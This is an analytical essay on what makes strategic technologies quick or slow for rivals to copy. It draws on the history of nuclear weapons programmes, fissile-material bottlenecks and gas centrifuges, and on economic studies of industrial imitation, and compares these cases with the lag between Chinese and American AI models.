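# What Makes a Strategic Technology Quick or Slow for Rivals to Copy, and How AI Compares

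## What is a replication lag, and what is it made of?

A replication lag is the time between the first working version of a technology and a rival's own version that matches its performance. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, a lag of four years, and China in 1964, a lag of nineteen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks artificial intelligence, estimates that Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Trade economists have written about an "imitation lag" between countries since the early 1960s. For a government, the lag is how long its advantage, or a rival's, can be expected to last.

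Which rival was quicker to "match performance" can depend on how performance is measured. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) lists the dates of the first nuclear tests. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, four years before China. But China was quicker to match the American hydrogen bomb, which adds nuclear fusion to fission and can be many times more powerful. China tested one in 1967, a year before France.

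The length of a lag also depends on whether one measures it backward or forward. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, and a forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. At the end of 1952, Britain had just tested its first atomic bomb and the United States its first hydrogen bomb. Looking backward, Britain was seven years behind, because the United States had tested its first atomic bomb in 1945. Looking forward, Britain was five years behind, because it tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957, though nobody could have known that figure in 1952. The two lags are equal only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from one level to the other.

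The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, draws the same distinction for AI and adds that a quoted "gap" is normally the backward-looking kind. The forward-looking kind is a forecast that rests on assumptions about talent, computing power and how fast both will grow. Lags are also hard to measure because progress comes in steps, and a follower's new product seldom exactly matches one of the leader's old ones. scaling01 therefore either uses the leader's nearest products above and below to set bounds on the lag, or fits a trend line to each side and measures the distance between the lines.

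### Six features that might set the length

Three features of a technology seem likely to hold a rival back. The first is a material bottleneck, a physical input or machine that the technology needs and few can make or buy. The most advanced computer chips depend on EUV lithography, which prints their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the machines, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress. A rival who cannot buy the machine has to develop it before making the chip, so the lag in copying the chip includes the lag in copying the machine.

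Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot. A rival can copy explicit knowledge, the kind that can be put into text, drawings, formulas or code. But MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a rival must re-create tacit knowledge unless experienced people pass it on in person, and that there is no reason in principle to expect re-creating it to be easier than creating it the first time.

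Systems integration means making many interdependent parts work together as a product that performs as required. The product can fail even when every part is familiar. The scientists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, at first thought they could get a gun from the military to shoot one piece of uranium into another. The gun had to shoot the uranium very fast and be the right size, shape and weight for a B-29 bomber. Neither the Army nor the Navy made such a gun, so the laboratory had to design most of it.

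Shared science, commercial sale and copyable objects should help a rival. Published research lets a follower start from the same place as the leader. After the discovery of nuclear fission became public in January 1939, the physicists Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Sale on an open market lets firms in a lagging country buy a product and take it apart. *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, a study of American and German machine-tool makers, lists this channel along with visiting exhibitions, reading patents and hiring foreign craftsmen. A rival can also reproduce some objects without knowing how the first maker arrived at them, and a computer file is the clearest example.

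Even a perfect copy is of little use to a follower without absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, suppliers and equipment to run, maintain and improve what it learns or steals. Within one technology, some of the six features can speed copying while others slow it. Much of the physics behind the atomic bomb was public, for example, but the material for it was extremely hard to produce. The length of the lag alone is not enough to determine which features mattered more.

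### Starting late and working slowly

A rival may be late because it started late or because the work took a long time. The lag therefore has two parts. The starting delay runs from the leader's success to when the rival begins in earnest, and the programme duration runs from then to the rival's own success. MacKenzie and Spinardi give dates for programme starts and first atomic tests, from which both parts can be calculated. Starting delays in the table run from the American test of 1945.

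| Country | Programme start | First atomic test | Starting delay (years) | Programme duration (years) | Replication lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 3 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 19 | 10 | 29 |

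The lags in the last column depend heavily on when each country began, so they are a poor measure of how hard the bomb was to build. France's lag was about twice Britain's, but both programmes took five years, and the eight-year difference comes entirely from their starting dates. China's lag was nearly five times the Soviet Union's. Its programme did take longer than those of the three followers before it, but ten of the nineteen years passed before that programme began. Across the five followers in the table, the lags range from four years to twenty-nine, while the programme durations range only from four to ten.

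France hesitated partly because of political opposition and partly because many there thought a bomb too ambitious for any country but a superpower. Britain's test in October 1952 undermined that belief. The French government committed itself in 1954 and set up two research centres the year after. MacKenzie and Spinardi find the same effect in the Soviet Union, where the American explosions of 1945, together with the threat that Soviet leaders saw in the West, turned a modest research effort into an all-out one. An existence proof, meaning the knowledge from someone else's success that a thing can be done, can shorten a starting delay even if it carries no technical detail.

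The starting delay therefore depends on how difficult the programme would be as well as on political will. A government that expects to fail, or cannot spare the engineers, puts off the attempt. Some of France's ten years probably reflect a realistic estimate of what the country could manage in the late 1940s.

The split between delay and duration, though not the total lag, also depends on what counts as starting in earnest. Ord, who treats major political commitment as a separate prerequisite from developing the bomb, records an official Soviet nuclear programme from 1939. It lost priority after the German invasion of 1941 and in 1943 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Counted from 1943, the Soviet programme took six years and started two years before there was an American bomb to copy. The American start is just as debatable. President Roosevelt gave his support in 1939, but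 a badly run committee oversaw the work for three years, and the United States then spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the first three ($1.8 billion against $15 million). Dating a programme from when a state commits resources on a large scale seems the most useful convention, and it fits the table.

Programme duration is a better guide to difficulty than the raw lag, though still a rough one. It depends on how urgent the work is, how much money it gets, and what skills and equipment are available, so MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to conclude that designing a nuclear weapon takes any particular number of years. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, had the most to find out and was still the fastest in the table. Every follower took longer because much of the craft was not written down. This includes the Soviet Union, which had a spy's detailed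 description of the American bomb, and Britain, some of whose scientists had worked on it.

### Inputs, learning and building

The time a programme takes can be divided further among three jobs. Getting inputs means obtaining the materials, machines and people. Learning means finding out how to make the technology work, from books, spies or experiments. Building means turning inputs and knowledge into a working product and testing it. This division is only an aid to discussion, since no real project separates the jobs so cleanly.

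Its use is that the jobs can overlap. Suppose that getting inputs takes *I* years and learning takes *K* years, that the two run side by side, and that building, which takes *B* years, has to wait for both. The programme then lasts

max(*I*, *K*) + *B*

years. With three years for inputs, two for learning and one for building, the total is four. If a spy delivers plans that cut the learning to a single year, the total is still four, because the team must wait for its materials anyway. If instead the team gets its materials a year sooner, the total falls to three. A further year saved on materials gains nothing, because learning now sets the pace. Speeding up a job helps only while the others are waiting for it.

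Uranium seems to have been a job of this kind for the Soviet Union. Ord cites the head of the Soviet programme as saying that uranium captured in Germany at the end of the war allowed the country to start its first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. It is harder to tell for the other bomb projects, because every country in the table had to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, while it was designing the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore see no way of knowing how long the design would have taken a team that had the material from the start.

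Some jobs are alternatives, and then the quickest successful route determines how long they take. Ord's diagram of the bomb's prerequisites uses "and" links where a project needs every item and "or" links where any one will do. A bomb required the basic concepts, political commitment and a development programme, but the programme could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to ordinary uranium, and separating it took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Plutonium was far cheaper to obtain but needed a much more difficult bomb design, in which explosives squeeze the metal inward from all sides. The Americans did not know which route would succeed, so they paid for both at once, and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other. Later programmes knew that both had worked, so they could save money by choosing one, as the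 Soviet Union did when it concentrated on plutonium.

One job can also depend on another, as when part of the learning has to wait for the inputs. Los Alamos first planned to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, based on tiny samples made in laboratory machines called cyclotrons. In the spring of 1944, its scientists found that plutonium from reactors gave off far more stray neutrons, enough to set off the reaction too early and waste most of the explosion. They could not have learned this from the earlier samples. They abandoned the plutonium gun that July.

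Most of the six features mainly affect one of the three jobs. A material bottleneck makes inputs harder to get, and an open market makes them easier to get. Learning takes longer when knowledge is tacit and less time when the science is shared. Systems integration matters late, during building and testing, when parts that worked separately have to work together for the first time. A copyable object can shorten all three jobs, because a rival who can duplicate the finished product may skip much of the work.

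### Models, weights and compute

The finished product in AI is a model, which is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It has learned to do this from data instead of following hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes today's models as networks of simple units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. The weights are useless at first. In training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it will do better. The weights contain what the model has learned. The developer can store them as a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it like any other.

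Compute is computing power, and training compute is the amount used to set the weights. For the longest stage of training, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights can be copied, but compute may be a material bottleneck because it depends on chips that few companies can make.

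## What have studies of ordinary industries found about the speed of copying?

Too few countries have built nuclear weapons to show which of the six features matters most. Researchers have many more cases in ordinary manufacturing, where they have measured how quickly firms copy one another across dozens of products. In this research, "copying" can mean transfer, in which the owner of a technology helps someone else use it, or imitation, in which a rival has to manage without that help.

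### Transfer and imitation in Swedish industry

In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, Zander and Kogut (1995) tested what speeds up transfer, meaning setting up production at a site abroad, and imitation, meaning a competitor bringing out its own version. Engineers and managers at the innovating firms answered a questionnaire about 35 major Swedish innovations introduced between 1960 and 1978, including a milk sterilizer, a beta-blocker for heart patients, a hydraulic rock drill and a telephone exchange.

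The questionnaire covered five characteristics of the knowledge needed to manufacture each product. *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (Kogut and Zander, 1993, reprinted 2003), an earlier paper from the same data, gives the wording for three. Codifiability is how far people can put the knowledge into documents or software. One statement was that a useful manual of the manufacturing process could be written. Teachability is how easily new workers learn the job, for instance by talking to skilled colleagues or studying blueprints. Complexity is the combined importance of four kinds of process: changing a material's physical properties, shaping it, cutting it to size and assembling parts. The other two characteristics were how far production depended on other systems and how much of it a competitor could work out from the product.

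Zander and Kogut found that firms transferred production sooner when the knowledge was easier to codify and teach. They report two other factors that affected how soon rivals imitated an innovation. Rivals were quicker when knowledge of the manufacturing process was already common among competitors, and slower when the innovator kept improving the product or the way it was made. Zander and Kogut had expected knowledge that was easy to codify and teach to be quicker to imitate too, which would have put firms in a dilemma, since a manual written for a new factory might also help competitors.

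The lists differ because the innovator helps its own new factory but not its competitors. The factory gets the manual, the drawings and a visit from the engineers, so its pace depends on how well these convey the knowledge. A competitor gets none of them and has to rely on what it already knows, which is another case of absorptive capacity. Written knowledge can still be useful to a rival that obtains it. If a spy or a departing employee brings the manual to a rival, the rival's position becomes closer to the new factory's, and codifiability should start to matter.

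Continuous improvement slows copying in a different way, because the follower has to catch up with a product that keeps getting better. Suppose a follower starts four steps behind and climbs three steps a year. It catches a leader who stands still in sixteen months. If the leader climbs one step a year, catching up takes two years, and if the leader climbs two, it takes four. A follower that copies the product it first saw may only match an old version. But the Swedish result could also mean that firms that keep improving their products are more skilled, and that their products would be hard to copy even if they stopped improving them.

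With 35 innovations, the study could easily have missed a real but modest effect, so codifiability's absence from the imitation list is weaker evidence than its presence on the transfer list. The test of complexity was particularly weak because the scale records how many kinds of process matter in the factory. Systems integration is mostly about how tightly the parts of the product depend on one another, which the scale barely measures. Hindsight may also have biased the answers, since an engineer who had watched competitors copy a product quickly might well conclude that everyone had known how to make it.

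The sample also consists of successes, so it leaves out products that nobody wanted to copy. The researchers drew it from a list limited to innovations with a patent, growing revenue and yearly sales of at least $3.5 million.

### Copying with the owner's help

Kogut and Zander also studied which recipients the firms chose. Of 82 transfers abroad, half went to wholly owned subsidiaries and half to outsiders, mainly licensees and joint ventures. Firms were more likely to choose a subsidiary when the knowledge was hard to codify, hard to teach or complex. Kogut and Zander estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in either codifiability or teachability roughly halves the odds that the recipient is a subsidiary, while the same rise in complexity nearly doubles them.

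They attribute the effect to people within a firm sharing habits and a vocabulary that let them pass on knowledge they cannot fully write down. But they could not collect detailed data on the recipients, so some of the effect may come from subsidiaries being more capable than licensees.

Copying a technology with help also costs money. Kogut and Zander cite a 1977 study by the economist David Teece of 27 technology transfers, in which transferring the know-how made up 2 to 59 per cent of the project's total cost. The transfer cost fell with each further transfer and was lower for more experienced recipients.

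Even units of the same company can find it hard to copy each other. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied 122 attempts in eight companies to copy a practice from the unit that did it best. He often found one unit performing twice as well as an otherwise comparable unit in the same company, and in extreme cases ten times as well. The main barriers to copying were that the recipient lacked the ability to take in and use new knowledge (absorptive capacity), the two units had a difficult relationship, or nobody could say exactly why the practice worked (causal ambiguity). These mattered more than unwillingness to share or to learn from outsiders, which had been the usual explanation.

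Szulanski measured how much trouble a transfer caused, which is only a rough guide to how long it took. Still, all of these recipients had the owner's permission, and most had its cooperation. Causal ambiguity should be a bigger problem for a rival, who cannot ask which details matter and may have to reproduce all of them to be safe.

### The cost and time of imitation

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first empirical study of imitation costs in 1981, which he summarises in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They obtained data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. On average, legally imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as the innovator had spent developing it, and took about 70 per cent as long.

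Mansfield measured "imitation time" from when the imitator began its own research to when it put the product on sale. The measure therefore excludes any delay before the imitator started. For 14 of the 48 products, no imitator had yet appeared, so their figures are the innovator's estimates of how long a copy would take.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the time ratio was either below 0.4 or above 1, so some imitators took longer than the innovator had. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the imitations were no better than the originals. In these cases, the innovator had often built up know-how from making related products. Mansfield notes that patents do not disclose this know-how and that rivals cannot easily get it for some time.

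Drugs were close to the opposite case. A competitor could often work out a new drug's composition and start making it quickly and cheaply, so the patent was the main obstacle. Firms estimated that a patent added about 30 per cent to the cost of imitating a drug, against about 7 per cent in electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products in the sample, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to publish something it was keeping secret. Both findings fit the idea that copying is easy when rivals can learn how to make a product by examining it or by reading a published description.

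Firms also learn about each other's work quickly. Mansfield (1985) asked 100 American firms how long their secrets lasted. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail what the product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

Together, Mansfield's two sets of averages show how a rival's lag can be much shorter than the time it spends copying. A product might take five years to develop, with the firm deciding on full development after the first year. Rivals hear of the decision a year and a half later. If they start at once and need 70 per cent of the innovator's five years, they work for three and a half years and finish at the end of year six, one year after the innovator. In practice many rivals would wait to see whether the product sells, which adds a starting delay. A successful launch ends that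 delay much as a successful bomb test did for France.

Rivals can also know about a product without being able to make it. In the 1981 study, competitors had imitated 60 per cent of the commercially successful patented products within four years. The other 40 per cent remained uncopied long after their details would normally have leaked. Some rivals may have been able to copy these products but seen no profit in it, for example because they lacked a well-known brand.

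*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses a different measure, the time before other researchers cite a piece of work. It reports a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, in the same companies and by the same method. A citation shows that someone has used an idea, which takes longer than hearing about it. The shorter lag for science is consistent with published science spreading more easily than industrial technique, though a citation doesn't show that anyone has made a working copy.

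### How soon competitors arrive

The lag between a new product's commercial launch and the arrival of competitors seems to have shrunk a great deal over the twentieth century. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured this lag for 46 major innovations in the United States. It averaged almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

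A tenfold fall does not necessarily mean that copying became ten times easier. Unlike Mansfield's imitation time, this interval includes the delay before rivals start, so a larger market or a better supply of investors could shorten it even if the engineering stayed just as hard. Rivals can also enter a market with a product that is worse than the leader's. Balzano and Giachetti (2026) define the speed of imitation more broadly, as how quickly a firm deliberately reproduces another's products, processes, technologies or strategic decisions. Because studies measure different things, their figures are seldom directly comparable.

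Once the first competitors have arrived, others tend to follow faster. The United States had three car makers in 1895 and more than 200 by 1910. It had two makers of personal computers in 1975 and more than 430 by 1992. Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, show that these two industries and 16 others grew along an S-shaped curve before weaker firms began to drop out. Their model assumes that outsiders learn from firms already in the business, either by meeting their people or by studying their products. If *k* firms make the product and *N* could potentially do so, the number of producers grows at the rate

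d*k*/d*t* = *γk*(*N* − *k*)

where *γ* measures how easily knowledge passes from one firm to another. Growth is slow at first because there are few producers to learn from. It is fastest when half the potential producers have entered, and then slows because few outsiders remain.

If this is right, the first follower's lag is a poor guide to the tenth's, because the tenth has nine more firms to learn from. The curve fits the car and computer data well, but this is only modest support for the explanation, since other models produce gradual diffusion from falling input prices without any learning between firms. Jovanovic and Wang's basic model also assumes that imitation costs nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Mansfield's 65 per cent, although they report that their findings hold when imitators must pay to enter.

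Patents did little to stop copying. Jovanovic and Wang cite surveys in which only about 18 per cent of American firms that do research seek any patent protection. They argue that when patents are weak, innovators rely on lead time to earn back their investment.

### From firms to states

In Mansfield's sample, the average imitator took 70 per cent as long as the innovator. Later atomic bomb programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, from 1.3 times as long for the Soviet Union to 3.3 times for India, partly because the Manhattan Project had a wartime budget and was very fast.

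The imitators were also in a different position from a government copying a secret weapon. Mansfield studied major firms in established industries, where an imitator could expect to find trained staff and suppliers nearby and could buy the product. A survey of 130 lines of business by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), as Jovanovic and Wang report it, found that firms learned about rivals' innovations mainly by taking products apart, talking to the innovator's employees, reading publications and patents, attending technical meetings, and licensing the technology. A government copying a secret weapon has to do without most of these sources or replace them with espionage.

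Firms and states also give up for different reasons. A firm abandons an imitation that will not be profitable, and Mansfield found that competitors were less likely to enter within four years when imitation was expensive. Completed imitations are therefore disproportionately the easy ones, and their average time will underestimate how long it takes to copy a technology that is expensive to imitate. A state that thinks its survival is at stake may continue regardless of cost. But the bomb table has a similar bias, because it lists only countries that succeeded and omits abandoned programmes.

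## How long can scarce materials hold a rival back?

A government willing to spend any amount can overcome many obstacles, but it can't buy a material that nobody will sell. The best-documented example is fissile material, which every nuclear weapon needs. It isn't found in nature ready to use, because uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and plutonium hardly occurs naturally. A country that knows how a bomb works can therefore still be years from having one.

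### Why the material cost more than the bomb

Up to the end of 1945, the Manhattan Project spent 63 per cent of its money on Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mainly to separate uranium-235, and 21 per cent on Hanford in Washington State, to make plutonium, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos received 4 per cent.

Most of the workers were at the plants too. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that the project employed about half a million people during the war, only a few thousand of them at Los Alamos. Hanford recruited nearly 100,000 people between 1943 and 1945, and nearly 50,000 of them lived in its construction camp at the peak, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. Oak Ridge also used a great deal of electricity for one site, about 0.9 per cent of the US total in August 1945, when consumption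 peaked. That figure comes from Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, which checked the records and found that the one-seventh share given in many accounts is too high.

The plants were so large because uranium-235 and plutonium are hard to produce in quantity. Chemical methods cannot separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, so engineers had to use a very slight difference in weight. Each pass through a separating device raises the proportion of uranium-235 only a little, so a plant has to repeat the step many times. One Oak Ridge plant pumped uranium gas through more than five million fine barriers. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, but a reactor has to make the plutonium first, and the used fuel contains only tiny amounts of it and is dangerously radioactive. Hanford needed three reactors, more than a million pieces of uranium fuel and chemical works 800 feet long. A design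 team, by contrast, has to solve its problems only once, and can do much of the work on paper and with small samples.

High cost does not prove that the material took the longest, since a government can spend a lot of money quickly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave better evidence to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). He had told Los Alamos to test a bomb as soon as it had enough material, and he recalled that the laboratory was three days late. The delivery of material therefore determined the test date to within days. Groves also said that if he had to duplicate the project in another country, his real worry would be the separation plants, not Los Alamos. But the laboratory had had more than two years to prepare, so its readiness does not show how quickly it could have finished if the material had come sooner.

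Britain's wartime experience is further evidence that the plants were the main obstacle. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes Britain as the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, in September 1941, when the British thought they were ahead of the Americans in the science. A year later, Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled men for even a pilot separation plant.

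### Groves's forecast

In the same testimony, in November 1945, Groves predicted that another country could match the basic science in about two years. He thought producing a bomb would take 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter", and five to seven with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which made precision machinery. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than four years later.

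Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces the forecast to Groves's low opinion of Soviet industry, which American industrialists shared. In June 1945 several of them had estimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build plants like their own. The head of Union Carbide's part of the work said at least ten years for the plant with the five million barriers. Westinghouse's president said at least three years, with help from captured Germans, for a plant that separated uranium with magnets. DuPont's president said at least four or five years for a plutonium plant like Hanford, assuming the Soviet Union already had the basic plans.

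The Soviet Union chose plutonium for its first bomb and had help from spies, so DuPont's estimate was about right. Groves's forecast was far longer than the estimate for even the slowest of these plants, and a rival needed only one of them to work.

Groves also thought that the West had most of the world's good uranium ore. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy up supplies. Groves had sent geologists around the world and gathered information on more than fifty countries, and in 1945 the Trust secured exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). That December, Groves reported in a secret letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, that the Trust's countries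 controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it.

That figure covered only existing production. The letter also covered large, low-grade deposits that countries might develop in ten years or more if they ignored the cost. The Trust's countries had 35 per cent of these, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves thought Russian ore would probably remain unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and the Soviet government came close to disregarding them.

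*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the best Western ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. At those grades, the Soviet Union needed 50 to 100 tonnes of ore for each tonne of uranium, whereas two tonnes or less of the best Western ore was enough. This made Soviet uranium much more expensive, but the country could still produce it.

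Much of the Soviet Union's early uranium came from abroad. According to the museum, most of the first ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, because the deposits in Central Asia were remote and would take years to open up. Steury emphasizes deposits in the Ural Mountains, which he says were in use by 1946. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough uranium for industrial-scale production. The shortage slowed the program, since uranium captured in Germany brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, but the delay was far shorter than Groves expected.

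### How the ore estimate misled the CIA

The CIA's forecasts were more accurate than Groves's but relied more directly on ore supply. In October 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

The CIA had good evidence that the programme was further along. Informants at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. In June 1947 analysts acknowledged that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because they estimated that the Soviet Union did not have enough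 ore to supply them.

That estimate put Soviet reserves at 2,200 tons and came from geological surveys made before the war, when few people had reason to look for uranium. By the end of 1960, the Soviet Union had probably obtained about 130,000 tons of recoverable uranium from its own territory and its satellites, according to an estimate summarised in Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023). The size of a material's known reserves depends partly on how hard people have looked for it, and a shortage gives them a reason to look harder.

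### Buying equipment and using less

A rival may also be able to buy what it needs. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, the CIA officer Henry Lowenhaupt describes a group of Soviet buyers who purchased about $3 million worth of goods in the United States after the war, apparently for the atomic programme. In the early 1950s, a Soviet office in Berlin was obtaining several million square feet of fine nickel mesh a year, probably for uranium separation. Nobody was selling the Soviet Union fissile material, but it could buy some of the equipment to make its own. To stop this, a leader has to control trade in many ordinary industrial goods as well as the scarce material.

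Better designs can reduce the amount of scarce material each weapon needs. After the first test in July 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested taking the uranium from the gun-type bomb and using it in several bombs of the more efficient implosion type (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Groves refused because he did not want the delay. A follower that learns the better design early, through espionage or published science, can build its first bomb with less material, which eases the bottleneck.

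### The gas centrifuge

The largest reduction in the cost of enriching uranium, which means raising its proportion of uranium-235, came from switching to a different process, the gas centrifuge. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier part collects towards the outside. In 1941 the American programme gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the method that used barriers. But the only laboratory developing centrifuges for the programme could not make them work well enough, and the programme dropped them in 1944. Diffusion worked, so after the war the United States had little reason to try centrifuges again.

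Engineers elsewhere kept working on centrifuges, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, drawing on a history by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp. In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner in the Soviet Union, worked with colleagues to solve the main mechanical problems. After his release in 1956 he promoted the machine in Europe and the United States. The American government tried to make the technology secret in 1960, but foreigners working abroad had already made the important advances. At least twenty countries have since built or acquired centrifuges.

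Kemp found that the improvements in enrichment used engineering ideas older than the Manhattan Project. If he is right, enrichment was enormously expensive in 1945 partly because people had not yet worked out how to do it more cheaply. It is hard to predict how long such a bottleneck will last, because a much cheaper method may already be possible.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reports Kemp's estimate that by the 1960s a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. By 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. Oak Ridge had cost $1.2 billion in the dollars of the time, although that paid for several processes and a lot of trial and error that later countries could avoid.

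Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. His evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. He concludes that technology controls can no longer stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want these weapons.

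Some centrifuge programmes were slow or failed, though. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the study, Kemp says that political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Libya had foreign technology to build on. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. These countries' programmes are therefore poor evidence that a state can develop centrifuges alone, although Kemp's study also lists more than a dozen countries that did so independently.

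Some of those countries, such as Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons. Their experience shows that many states can make a centrifuge, but it is weaker evidence of how long they would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Kemp makes a strong case that a state no longer needs an effort on the scale of Oak Ridge. The case that nearly any state could succeed quickly is weaker, because he accepts that such a state must still know how to run a research and development programme. The centrifuge made the material much less of a bottleneck, so a state's absorptive capacity now matters more.

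### When a bottleneck lasts

A bottleneck is more likely to last when there are few potential suppliers as well as few current ones. The Trust controlled nearly all existing uranium production, but other countries had ore and could mine it if they were willing to pay. A rival that needs an EUV lithography machine, by contrast, has to buy one from ASML or learn to build its own.

How long a scarce material can hold a rival back also depends on whether it has a substitute. Since 1945, no country has found a way to build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, but the ways of meeting that requirement have changed. Plutonium can replace uranium-235, poor ore can replace rich ore, and centrifuges can replace diffusion plants. Controlling any one of these therefore gives a leader much less power than controlling fissile material itself.

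Large plants give a leader a better chance to notice a rival's programme and interfere. Wellerstein describes how CIA analysts studied a Soviet magazine's photograph of the inside of a power station near Sverdlovsk. Over several months they worked out that a huge amount of electricity was going to an unknown site, which turned out to be a diffusion plant. A centrifuge plant can be small and use little power, so it is much harder to find. But detection prolongs a bottleneck only if the leader can act on it, for example by cutting off supplies. By the time the CIA found the diffusion plant, the Soviet Union could run it without Western help.

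Rising demand can make a bottleneck last even when supply is growing. A rival needs only a fixed amount of material to test a first bomb, however much the leader has, but it needs far more to match the leader's arsenal. At the end of 1950, more than a year after its first test, the Soviet Union had five atomic bombs and the United States had 298. Brown notes that even the United States was critically short of uranium in the late 1940s because its programme was growing so fast. When each new version of a technology needs more of a scarce input, as leading AI models have needed more compute, a rival with enough to match the old version may still be unable to match the new one.

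## How much of bomb-making cannot be written down, and could the bomb be uninvented?

A state that has enough fissile material still has to turn it into a weapon. Much of the knowledge needed to do this is public. The US government published a history of the Manhattan Project in 1945, and by the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book covered the design of atomic and hydrogen bombs. But MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that documents are not enough to build a bomb, and that the world could therefore, in a sense, uninvent it.

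MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, or skill learned through practice, as well as the explicit knowledge recorded in documents. Unlike documents, this skill disappears if people stop practising it. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the last people with the skill would die without passing it on. A country that later wanted the bomb would still have the old documents, but it would have to re-create the skill, perhaps with as much effort as the first time, so it would be reinventing the bomb rather than copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore reject the usual view that humanity can no more forget the bomb than it can forget fire, which they think wrongly treats the documents as sufficient.

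Few people dispute that some scientific skills pass mainly from person to person. Dennis (2013) gives the example of the cyclotron in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. The Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from a member of the group. It is more doubtful that bomb-making depends heavily on such skills, or that re-creating them would be about as hard as creating them was.

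### Los Alamos and its designers

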